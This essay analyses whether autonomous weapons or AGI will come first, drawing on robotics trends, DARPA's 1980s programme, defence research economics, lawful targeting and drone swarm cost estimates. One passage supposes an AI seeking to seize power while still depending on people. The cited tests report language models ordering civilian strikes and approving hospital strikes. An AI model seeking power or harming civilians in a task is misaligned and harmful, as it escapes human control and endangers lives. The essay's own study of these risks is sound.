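Trends in AI's inputs favour early progress in intellectual work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, put the doubling time for computation per dollar at about two years and for the efficiency of AI algorithms at a year or less. At those rates, a dollar would buy nearly three times as much effective computation each year. Davidson and Hadshar guessed that robot technology doubles in efficiency only every one to four years. These rates don't show how far away AGI is, but they suggest that AI's intellectual abilities will keep improving faster than its physical ones.

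### Why software has outrun robots

Developers can train a language model on an enormous stock of existing text, but no comparable record exists of how hands move when they fold a sheet or fit a pipe. Developers must create one by having people steer robots through tasks or by letting robots try the tasks themselves, and a failed attempt can break something. Google ran an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but later closed it, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*.

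According to Coefficient Giving, the research group Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with only about 1% as much computation as leading AI models in other areas. Lack of data seems to limit them more than lack of chips. The data shortage could ease quickly, since working robots can record more data and simulations are improving.

Even with better data, robots would still have poor hands. An average man can lift 40 kilograms or more with two hands. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry nine kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its makers called the world's most advanced five-fingered hand, could carry four. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand was advertised as having 17 sensors and another had 94. Inference Magazine took these comparisons from an earlier article, and robot hands have been improving, but modest improvements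 would not close such a large gap in touch.

Robots also take longer than AI to produce in large numbers. Once developers have trained a powerful AI, they can run millions of copies. Forethought estimated that factories would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone had designed a perfect one.

An attack drone avoids most of these problems. It doesn't need fingers, because it touches nothing until it hits its target. In the final approach, its software has to keep one object in view and steer towards it, and the war has produced plenty of video to train it on. A system called Delta, which Fedorov helped to develop, collects vast amounts of drone footage, and Britain plans to train its own military AI on Ukrainian data, according to AFP. A one-way drone also needs to work only once, while a household robot must work safely for years. An army that pays about $2,900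 per drone can afford many misses, but hitting the wrong people is harder to accept, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia showed.

Progress in drones may reveal little about progress in general-purpose robots. Coefficient Giving listed the spillover between military drones, self-driving cars, industrial robots and humanoids as an open question. The spillover seems limited, because Ukraine's ground robots still can't clear a trench even when people control them.

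### If AGI came first, how soon would robots follow?

The answer differs for weapons that factories can already make and for robots that could replace people at physical work generally.

Existing weapons could become autonomous almost as soon as human-level AI arrives. A reader replying to Inference Magazine argued that a superhuman AI would find robotics no harder than remote control, since people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours. Ukraine's remote-controlled robots offer some support for this. They already haul supplies, evacuate the wounded and fire machine guns, so an AI that could do the operator's job would not have to wait for better hardware. Jamming could still cut off an AI running in a distant data centre, just as it can cut off a human pilot, but the AI could presumably also write better software for the small computers on board.

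Robots that could replace workers in general would take longer. The most detailed estimate comes from a note by Forethought, which called the note rough and expressed limited confidence in its conclusions. Forethought expects an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more and better machines, to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research.

**AI directs human workers.** People would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them on each task and reorganise whole factories. Forethought guessed that workers would become about twice as productive, that firms would become about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs. Multiplying these gives about a twelvefold rise in physical output, rounded down to tenfold. The estimate for firms may be too high, because the best firms may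 owe some of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply.

**Robots would replace human workers and build more robots.** A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and eventually more factories, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimated that with unlimited AI labour and current technology, the first doubling would take about a year.

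It reached this figure in two ways. US manufacturers' physical capital is worth roughly two years of their output, so factories that made only more factories might double in about two years, or faster under skilled AI management. Alternatively, a $100,000 humanoid robot working day and night might do $240,000 worth of labour a year and pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories lengthens that to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one. The note's main text gives a result of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

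**Robot production speeds up.** Robots become cheaper as factories gain experience. Forethought expected, based on other industries, that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. It thought doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, perhaps through nanotechnology, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

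Forethought did not add up how long all this would take, but its assumptions allow a rough calculation. The table shows the years from the first fully automated factories until robots double in less than two weeks:

| First doubling takes | Growth rate doubles after 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 18 years | 30 years |

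An army could get its robots before this process ends. If the stock started at 100,000 robots and took one year to double the first time, it would pass a million within about two to three and a half years.

### The sceptics' reply

The table starts from fully automated factories, which the sceptics doubt AGI would deliver quickly. Inference Magazine objected that forecasts of fast robotics leave out the actual engineering. It described projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, to develop artificial skin, synthetic muscles and joints that need fewer gearboxes. AI could suggest materials and layouts for all three, but someone would still have to build the skin and see whether it survived a month of hard use. Simulation would be an imperfect substitute for such trials, so AI should reduce their number but not eliminate them.

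Another reader expected a substantial delay between superintelligent AI and an economy that could run without human labour, because people would have to build the first new factories and power plants, which takes years. Until then, an AI that wanted to seize power would still depend on people to keep it running.

Forethought already allowed for some of this, because its first stage relies on human workers and it expected physical progress to lag behind intellectual progress. The remaining disagreement is about how much physical testing good simulations can replace. If they can replace most of it, useful general robots might follow AGI within a few years. If each new muscle or sensor needs many rounds of prototypes, a gap of a decade or more seems easily possible.

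That delay would protect people from armies of humanoid robots but not from autonomous drones, which existing factories could build in the meantime. If AGI came first, autonomous weapons would therefore probably stay scarce for months or a few years, unless governments or the AGI itself kept militaries from building them for longer.

The opposite interval, with autonomous weapons but no AGI, has no such limit. Having drones that recognise propane tanks does not bring AGI closer, so the interval could last as long as AGI takes to develop. If autonomous weapons were widespread in 2028 and AGI arrived in 2030, it would last two years. At the 0.1% yearly risk used in the simple model of the two orders, that would reduce the chance of survival by 0.2%. If AGI took until 2050, the reduction would be about 2.2%.

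## Do military robot programmes take resources from general AI research or feed it?

How long people live with autonomous weapons but no AGI depends partly on how weapons programmes affect AGI research. They could slow it down by taking money and people from it, or speed it up by paying for things that AGI developers also need. In the 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promised Congress military robots to fund work on machine intelligence. Most of the promised machines failed, but civilian researchers gained a good deal from the work. Companies now fund so much general AI research that armies have less power to slow it down or speed it up.

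### What would count as crowding out?

Military robot programmes could crowd out general AI research, meaning that their growth would reduce the money, people or attention it receives. Governments might fund drones instead of AI laboratories, arms makers might hire away researchers, and the two fields might compete for the same chips. Public worry about killer robots might leave less attention for the risks of general AI. Even if general AI research lost none of these resources, military funders could steer it towards narrow problems or insist on secrecy.

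Military robot programmes could also feed general AI research, an effect economists call crowding in. An army might pay for chip-making, software or student training, which companies are slow to fund because their competitors would benefit too.

Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise. If Congress would otherwise have spent a drone budget on tanks, buying drones takes nothing from AGI research. The claim that *beneficial* AGI suffers needs further argument. In the simple model of the two orders, slower AGI research means more years of danger from robots, but also more time for safety work. Crowding out is clearly bad only if it takes resources from safety research or the more careful developers.

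### DARPA's billion-dollar attempt

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). The planned machines would see, hear, speak and think like a human, so the programme was a military attempt at something close to AGI.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought nobody in Washington would pay for that, so he built the pitch around three military systems: a robot scout vehicle, an aide for fighter pilots and a planning system for commanders. The promise of military machines therefore raised money for general research. But Japan had just announced a large AI programme, which alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did, so Congress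 might have funded some of this research anyway.

The defence company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build the scout, the Autonomous Land Vehicle. In its first demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres at roughly one metre per second. It passed a harder test that November, but shadows and changes in the light continued to cause it problems. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes all three projects in detail, but it draws heavily on Roland and Shiman and so does not independently confirm their account.

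Preparing for demonstrations then took over the project. The engineers might start six months ahead. For one event, they used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the test road but not in a parking lot. The Army had never asked for a robot scout. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

Critics of military funding fear this, since a demand for visible results pulled engineers away from research. But the same programme also paid for research. DARPA's yearly budget for research on computer vision rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. One of its managers, Ronald Ohlander, wanted to see what a university could do with much less money than Martin Marietta had, and Carnegie Mellon University received $1.2 million for its first two NavLab vehicles. The researchers had no yearly speed targets, so they could try slow methods that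 looked promising. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at the university, published a paper on ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. By 1995 a NavLab vehicle using a successor to ALVINN had driven from Washington to San Diego, steering itself 98% of the way.

The Pilot's Associate combined five "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In a 1988 simulation, it took 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. DARPA expected faster computers to solve this problem, and they were on the way. But the software also couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them, and the project faded out around 1991 without being installed in a standard cockpit.

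The Navy's Battle Management systems worked, cutting some planning tasks at Pearl Harbor from fifteen hours to as little as ninety minutes. Secrecy hindered the research but didn't stop it. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearance, so they invented data that they hoped resembled the real data, delivered a new version of the system twice a year and waited to hear how it had performed.

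### What civilian research inherited

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme never produced machine intelligence. Its expert systems could not be combined into one general reasoning system, and by the end of the 1980s DARPA had turned to building faster computers. Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme failed because its parts were never connected to each other.

Several of those parts were useful outside the military. DARPA supported MOSIS, a service that let university researchers get their chip designs manufactured. MIT's speech recognition work found commercial partners when the DARPA money ended. The programme also helped show that computers with very many processors working in parallel could do practical work. But Thinking Machines, which DARPA had supported to build such computers, went bankrupt in 1994, and some people blamed the agency for sheltering it from the market for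 too long.

Military robot programmes also drew on civilian technology. Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab vehicle ran on a laptop to which Strategic Computing had contributed nothing.

The clearest case of a military programme crowding out AI research involved missile defence, not robots. When Congress imposed automatic budget cuts in the mid-1980s, President Reagan protected his missile defence project, so the cuts fell disproportionately on programmes like Strategic Computing, which funded AI research for the military.

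On balance, Strategic Computing supports the claim that military money feeds civilian computing, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. DARPA's main AI investment was in expert systems, while today's leading systems are neural networks. In this programme, neural networks came from a student on a side project, and nobody can say whether a civilian funder would have paid for that work, ALVINN. The historians who studied the programme also never had complete access to DARPA's records, and DARPA, which had commissioned their study, withdrew its funding before they had finished.

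### What happens to private research when defence research grows?

Some of DARPA's contractors put in their own money. Lockheed and McDonnell, which together received $22 million for the Pilot's Associate, were each willing to cover half the development costs because they hoped to win a fighter contract. DARPA gave Texas Instruments $6 million for a specialised AI chip on the condition that the company spend $6 million of its own on software. But these contributions don't prove that DARPA's funding increased private research spending, since a company may move the money from another project.

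Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for the effect in data on 26 industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead if governments put money into industries that were already growing, because public and private research would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

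To get round this, they used changes in a country's total defence research, which depend mostly on wars, elections and terrorist attacks. American spending rose under Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of September 2001. These swings affect aerospace far more than textiles, because aerospace always gets a larger share of the defence money. They therefore predicted each industry's defence funding from the national total and the industry's fixed share. If private research then responds more strongly in aerospace than in textiles, the defence money is the likely cause.

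Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research increased private research spending, an effect called crowding in. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in research that companies paid for themselves. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, about $3.0 billion of defence research led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. They suggested several reasons. Public money can pay for a laboratory that then makes a private project worth doing, firms can learn from one another's government-funded work, and some firms can't easily borrow to pay for research.

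They also found an effect abroad. More government-funded research in the American chemical industry, for example, raises private research in the German one. By the same logic, a country that funds military AI could speed up AI research in rival countries. But the data don't cover China, the rival that Goertzel's audience asked about, because it is not an OECD member.

This is good evidence against the idea that defence research generally displaces private research, but it is harder to apply to AGI because the study measured how much companies spend on research, not what they study. If defence contracts led firms to double their work on narrow drone software, that would count as crowding in but do little for AGI. The study also covered research funding, while most of the Pentagon's current drone money is for buying and operating equipment or defending against drones. It did not compare defence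 research with other public research, which might do more for private innovation per dollar.

The percentages can't simply be applied to AI either. Suppose, for illustration, that governments fund $1 billion of AI research a year and companies fund $100 billion. A 10% increase in public funding would be $100 million. At the estimated rate, private research would then rise by about $5 billion, which is fifty times the public increase and implausibly large. The estimate makes sense in industries such as aerospace, where public and private research are of similar size.

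A shortage of specialised engineers could also reverse the effect. Moretti and colleagues noted that crowding out can occur when an industry can't quickly find more of them, because new public money then only draws people away from private work. If few people can lead the development of an advanced AI model, this is more likely in AI than in an industry that has many ordinary engineers to hire.

### Money, people and chips today

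The Pentagon has requested $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" in fiscal 2027, about 45 times Strategic Computing's average annual spending, before adjusting for inflation. The largest technology companies each spend far more than $4.5 billion a year on AI data centres, so even if the whole amount came out of general AI research, the loss would be modest. The rest of the Drone Dominance request is larger, but most of it would pay for things that need factories more than AI researchers.

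Armies also buy general AI directly, which helps fund the companies trying to build AGI. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system from the software company Palantir that uses language models to recommend military decisions. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses of its products in early 2024.

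Military robots seem to compete little with general AI research for chips so far, because a drone has little room, power or cooling for a large computer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the chips in Shield AI's V-Bat, an aircraft that can fly in autonomous swarms, with those whose export the United States restricts. The V-Bat's computer performs 100 trillion operations per second, while the export limit at the time was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. The V-Bat's chips are also made with an older manufacturing process, so they don't compete for the most advanced production lines. Some military systems that aren't robots, such as those that run large language models for commanders, would compete for data-centre chips.

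It is harder to count how many AI experts military programmes take from general research. Governments can press companies and universities to lend their experts, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected more of this. They reported that several leading Chinese universities had already taken part in AI weapons work. But some researchers refuse. In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to give up a Pentagon contract that could have made drone strikes more accurate. Such refusals limit how much talent the military can take, at least where employees are free to protest.

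Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained that autonomous weapons had recently received much less attention than superintelligent AI. If either topic is crowding the other out of public debate, they think AGI is crowding out autonomous weapons.

### How many AGI projects had military ties?

Baum (2017) tried to list every active attempt to build AGI in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely for *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72. Only nine of these had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research and sometimes for tactical uses. The 2020 survey identified no major military effort to build AGI for strategic advantage.

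The wider search also found projects the first survey had missed, which raised the count for 2017 from 45 to 70. Allowing for this, Fitzgerald and colleagues found slightly fewer projects with military ties in 2020 than in 2017, and more projects in private companies, which accounted for about half the total in 2020.

A project count may not show where most of the work happens, since the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The surveys also relied on public information, mostly in English, so a secret military programme would not appear in them. Data from 2020 is also old for this field. Still, the surveys show that AGI research could grow without military backing, and that some projects were still receiving military money, as Goertzel once had.

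Fitzgerald and colleagues identified a group of academic AGI projects that sought knowledge for its own sake and did no work on safety. Many of them had funding from military agencies such as DARPA. That doesn't show that the funding caused the neglect of safety, because most of the 72 projects surveyed did no safety work. But it does show that military money can support AGI research without making AGI any safer.

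### Could autonomous weapons close off open research?

In a paper mostly about whether autonomous weapons make wars more likely, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also saw a danger to AI research. They expected such weapons to become central to national defence, possibly within five to ten years. Machine learning and robotics would then be critical defence technologies, and governments with a lead would try to keep it. They might restrict exports, review or censor papers, refuse visas to foreign researchers and divide knowledge among people with security clearances.

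They thought these restrictions would hurt civilian scientists without keeping the weapons from spreading. The software for autonomous weapons overlaps with software for driverless cars and warehouse robots, much of it is free to download, and people all over the world know how to use it. The weapons can also run on modest chips, as the V-Bat shows. They suggested that governments protect military datasets and finished weapons software instead.

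In a cautionary case from the early Cold War, the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-American rocket scientist who went on to become the father of China's rocket programme. The paper also cites recent American visa bans on some Chinese researchers.

The prediction of more secrecy is plausible, but autonomous weapons may not be the main cause. Some prominent AI researchers have asked for strict controls because they fear what advanced AI could do by itself or in the hands of criminals. The export limits on chips also fit large AI models better than drones, which can use chips far below the threshold. If governments come to see AGI as a source of strategic power, they could restrict research even if no army had autonomous weapons, in which case developing AGI before military robots would not keep the field open.

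Openness may also not always be good in the long run. Publishing everything helps outsiders find flaws and lets safety researchers share their methods, but it also gives the latest techniques to the least careful developers. The worst result would be secrecy that hides safety problems from the public without slowing the race between rival states.

### Does robotics research bring AGI nearer?

People who think military robot programmes feed general AI research often argue from evolution. Natural selection produced general intelligence in animals that had to perceive their surroundings and move through them, so building robots that do this might lead researchers to general intelligence too. A more specific worry concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training has ended. A robot in an unfamiliar place needs this ability, and a method that worked in robots might also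 work in an AI without a body.

Evolution shows that this path can lead to general intelligence, but not that engineers need to take it or that it is the quickest. Language models have advanced faster than robots without taking it. Recent ideas have also tended to move from general AI to robotics. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, credited general advances in machine learning with making the new autonomous weapons possible. General AI has advanced largely with enormous models, while robots usually have to run small ones on small chips.

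ALVINN could support either side. A driving problem led a student to an inventive use of neural networks years before most of the field adopted them. But ALVINN applied an existing training method, and an AI that steers a van is a long way from one that does a scientist's work.

The disagreement is mainly about whether AGI needs some ability that researchers would develop much later if nobody were building robots. Continual learning is the best candidate, but researchers can also study it in software agents, which are cheaper to run and can't be damaged in collisions.

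Military robots also differ in how much they could contribute to general AI research. A drone that only chases a marked target offers little, but a ground vehicle that crosses unfamiliar rough country could offer more because it has to deal with more surprises. DARPA has just finished testing such vehicles with the Army and the Marines in a programme called RACER, which produced algorithms and data for several kinds of vehicle. DARPA (2026) predicted that the programme would inspire a new wave of private investment. Even if it does, most of that money could go to improving lorries and tractors without bringing AGI much nearer.

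## What good and harm could military robots do before AGI arrives?

Military robot programmes probably won't bring AGI much nearer, so people could live with autonomous weapons for years before it arrives. The 0.1% yearly chance of a permanent disaster from robots in the simple model of the two orders was only an assumption. How realistic it is depends on whether robots kill the wrong people, make wars more common, kill on a huge scale themselves or help to start a nuclear war. Robots could also spare soldiers, and perhaps civilians, from harm in those years.

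### Does lawful killing need human-level judgement?

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain. Some people believe no machine can do this without understanding a situation as a person does. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd or a policeman, and camera footage often isn't enough to tell which. If this view is right, most autonomous weapons can't be lawful until AGI exists. Armies might still use them earlier, because weapons can be effective without meeting these legal requirements.

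A fighter pilot made a similar argument to Goertzel at the 2009 meeting with US officers. Pilots must memorise hundreds of rules of engagement, which tell them when they may use force, and the rules change often for political reasons. Nobody can remember them all during a flight, so pilots rely a good deal on intuition. The pilot concluded that an AI couldn't make the right choices, because it would have to interpret the rules in context. Goertzel had seen the same problem in a simulation for a military agency. The simulated soldiers followed doctrine, so they didn't act much like real soldiers, who departed from it when the situation required.

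Goertzel nevertheless thought a machine might do better than the pilot. It could remember every rule and apply it quickly, and if it also learned from experience, it would have the pilot's kind of judgement too. He was surely right about memory. But the pilot doubted its judgement, and Goertzel expected good judgement only from machines that also had empathy and a grasp of past cases. Such a machine sounds a lot like AGI, so his reply does little to show that lawful robots could be built before AGI.

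Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" was meant to need much less than human-level AI. It would check each attack a robot proposed against a fixed set of rules and block any that broke them. A robot also doesn't fear for its life, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier might shoot. The usual objection is that applying the rules is easier than recognizing what they apply to. A governor can protect a hospital only if something has identified the building as a hospital.

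A governor should therefore work best where it has little to recognise. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, noted that dozens of countries have for years defended their ships with automatic guns that shoot down missiles. A missile's speed distinguishes it from nearly all civilian traffic, but it is much harder to tell who is a civilian on a city street.

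Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, thought people in this debate overrated human soldiers. In a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that soldiers learn to fight as a mechanical procedure, and that their rules of engagement are already an algorithm. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a separate centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew shoots. Nobody in the chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, a commander is often blamed for setting up bad procedures, and Bogosian thought a robot's engineers could be blamed in the same way.

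This is a good answer to the complaint that killing by machine is uniquely thoughtless, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can replace the people in the chain. Any of them may notice something the procedure doesn't cover, such as children near the target, and ask for a second look.

### Recent evidence on AI targeting

The most detailed recent test concerns language models that advise commanders, not the software that steers drones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They measured how often each model recommended something lawful when a legal constraint applied:

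| Models | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85% to 92% |
| Three large open models | 76% to 82% |
| Three small models | 31% to 39% |
| The same small models, heavily compressed | 7.5% to 14.5% |

The small models matter because a robot can't carry the hardware that large models need. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop as a stand-in for battlefield hardware. Compression, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, made the models somewhat faster. They still averaged 17 to 20 seconds per decision, against a target of five.

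Models that identified the applicable legal constraints more often also complied more often. Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from missing a constraint rather than identifying it and violating it anyway. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. This supports the objection to the ethical governor, because a rule can't prevent a violation if the machine doesn't identify that it applies.

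The exact percentages deserve less trust. Three military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the nine AI models being tested did the scoring. A score of 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing how human officers would do on the same scenarios.

Older models did badly in a different kind of test. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for rival nations over many turns. All three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 an average of 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected harm rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall tested public models, not versions adapted for military use, and offered the results as a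 proof of concept.

The models in both tests read text descriptions of their targets, but a drone has to recognise targets through a camera. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) warns that recognition software is brittle. A system trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. If engineers later tune a system for the one region where they test it, its performance may drop even in surroundings that were part of its training, and an army might not find this out until a war.

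The worst recent targeting error involved AI but no autonomous weapon. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The site had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it that way. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

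According to Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to sort intelligence and help choose targets, and some expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. As The New Indian Express points out, the reporting doesn't show that an AI decided to attack the school, and the American commander said that people made the final decisions. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

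A robot that remembered the rules perfectly could have made the same mistake if it had used the same database. Speed also made the mistake harder to catch. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer thought Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had warned two years earlier that "human-in-the-loop" was coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why.

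AI could also make such mistakes rarer. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to an unnamed source in Hindustan Times. A tool that only flags possible errors seems much safer than one that picks targets, because its false alarms waste time rather than kill people.

A weapon doesn't always need AGI to kill lawfully. Automatic guns can do this in simple settings, and the best language models usually recognise legal limits when given a description of the scene. But there is little evidence yet that a machine small enough to fit on a drone can kill lawfully in a crowded city.

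### Would fewer dead soldiers mean more wars?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) expected autonomous weapons to make the world more dangerous even if engineers solve these problems and the weapons harm no more civilians than human soldiers do. Governments hesitate to attack partly because voters dislike seeing their own soldiers die. If robots do the fighting, a government loses less support at home when it attacks, so it may attack more often. Better engineering won't help, because better robots let a government risk even fewer soldiers.

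They expected a robot army to make it easier to win public support at home for invading a much weaker country. The defenders couldn't deter the invader by killing its soldiers, so they might turn to terrorism or assassination. Countries of similar strength would find it easier to start small clashes with each other, and each clash could grow into a larger war. Wars with few people on the battlefield would also be harder for journalists to cover, which would make war crimes easier to hide.

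Bogosian replied that machines cost money too, so a government that cared equally about losing soldiers and losing machines would be no more willing to fight. Another reply was that if protecting soldiers is bad because it makes war easier, then body armour and medics are bad as well. A third was that a country can be compensated for a wrecked robot but not for a dead soldier, so a clash between machines may be easier to settle peacefully.

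He conceded that governments will go to great lengths to avoid losing their own people, and tried to estimate how much this matters. Assuming that half of all war casualties are civilians, he estimated that robots would raise total casualties only if governments valued losing machines instead of soldiers at more than a third of the whole cost of a war. He thought the overall effect could go either way, with robots doing more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions.

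The number of lives military robots save depends partly on whether one side or both sides use them. Suppose a war fought without robots kills 100 people, made up of 50 civilians and 25 soldiers from each side. If both sides replace their soldiers with robots, 50 people die, so total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. If only one side does, 75 people die, and a one-third increase in wars would cancel the benefit.

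When a strong country invades a weak one, the invader's soldiers might account for only 5 of every 100 deaths. Replacing them with robots would prevent those five deaths, but an increase of just over 5% in the number of such wars would cancel the gain. Those deaths may have been the invading government's main political worry, so removing them could lead to more invasions. Bogosian's case is therefore fairly strong for wars between equals, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues have a much better argument about wars against weak opponents.

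Neither side has measured how much robots change a government's willingness to fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues pointed to the past century, when dominance in a new military technology didn't always bring stability and sometimes led to more small conflicts and terrorism. This history is suggestive, but many other things also changed during the century.

Bogosian also observed that remote-controlled machines keep soldiers out of danger just as autonomous ones do. Most of the robots fighting in Ukraine still seem to have human operators. Delaying only autonomous weapons would therefore leave much of the temptation to attack. Autonomy would still add to that temptation, because one person can send out many autonomous machines, and they can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links.

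### Are cheap swarms weapons of mass destruction?

A reader commenting on Bogosian's post wrote that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour. The bullet costs almost nothing, but someone has to aim it. A small drone that finds and kills one person removes most of that labour, so a few people could kill a great many without commanding an army.

In an estimate described by Maas and colleagues, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested that such drones could cost as little as $100 each. If delivery doubles the cost and half the drones fail, each death would cost $400, and an attack that kills 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

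For comparison, Maas and colleagues cited estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a single North Korean nuclear warhead, and $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. A swarm would thus cost about as much as one nuclear weapon, but it wouldn't need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are among the main obstacles to building a bomb. Maas and colleagues also quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thought swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not that of most modern nuclear weapons.

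The $100 price is a guess about mass production. The Pentagon's current plan for small drones works out to about $2,900 each, which would raise the cost of the same attack to about $1.2 billion. That estimate may be too high, because the Pentagon's drones are larger and fly farther than Aguirre's would need to. Many governments could afford $1.2 billion, but almost no terrorist group could.

Maas and colleagues counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubted that drone swarms would cause one soon, partly because armies were buying too few drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that countries would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That forecast is badly out of date, since the Pentagon alone plans to buy about 340,000 drones in two years. If half of those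 each killed one person, the whole order would kill 170,000 people, well short of a million.

Their other reason has held up better. States that want to kill on such a scale already have nuclear weapons, and a swarm wouldn't obviously give them anything new except the ability to kill selectively. Maas and colleagues mentioned genocide and mass repression inside a country as dangers that need more study, and a government might well prefer drones for these, because a nuclear bomb would destroy its own cities.

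Drones may also help people defend themselves. One commenter on Bogosian's post argued that cheap insect-sized drones would give counterterrorism agencies a powerful way to find the workshops where terrorists build their own drones. That might work against terrorists, but it would not help people whose own government controls the drones.

### Turchin's conditions for a global catastrophe

Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, asked what would have to happen before swarms could threaten everyone. He named four conditions:

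- AGI arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing.
- Factories can make drones very cheaply, for less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- Armies come to treat swarms as strategic weapons for attack, able to kill civilians.

Under the first condition, military robots come first and AGI arrives much later. Turchin thought superintelligence would have to come at least several years after engineers had fitted good targeting AI into small drones, because otherwise nobody would have time to build enough drones.

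To calculate the cost, he assumed a world of 10 billion people and drones that each kill one person without fail. At the time, the cheapest small camera drones sold for about $30, so one for every person would cost $300 billion. He assumed that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, or $10 per drone.

He then estimated how far mass production could lower the price. Using a standard calculator for manufacturing costs, he found that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each to a seventh, an 18% fall every time output doubles. The factory cost would drop from just under $10 to about $1.30 per drone. At that price, ten billion drones would cost $13 billion, and $100 billion would buy about 77 billion, several for each person on Earth.

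The thousandfold increase would be hard to achieve. Turchin relied on a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021. Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at only about 5 million and expected annual sales to reach 9.6 million by 2030. At the 2030 rate, making ten billion drones would take more than a thousand years. Even if output doubled every two years, as Turchin's forecast assumed, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. An AI-driven manufacturing boom could be much faster, but it would probably come with or after AGI, when the first condition would no longer hold.

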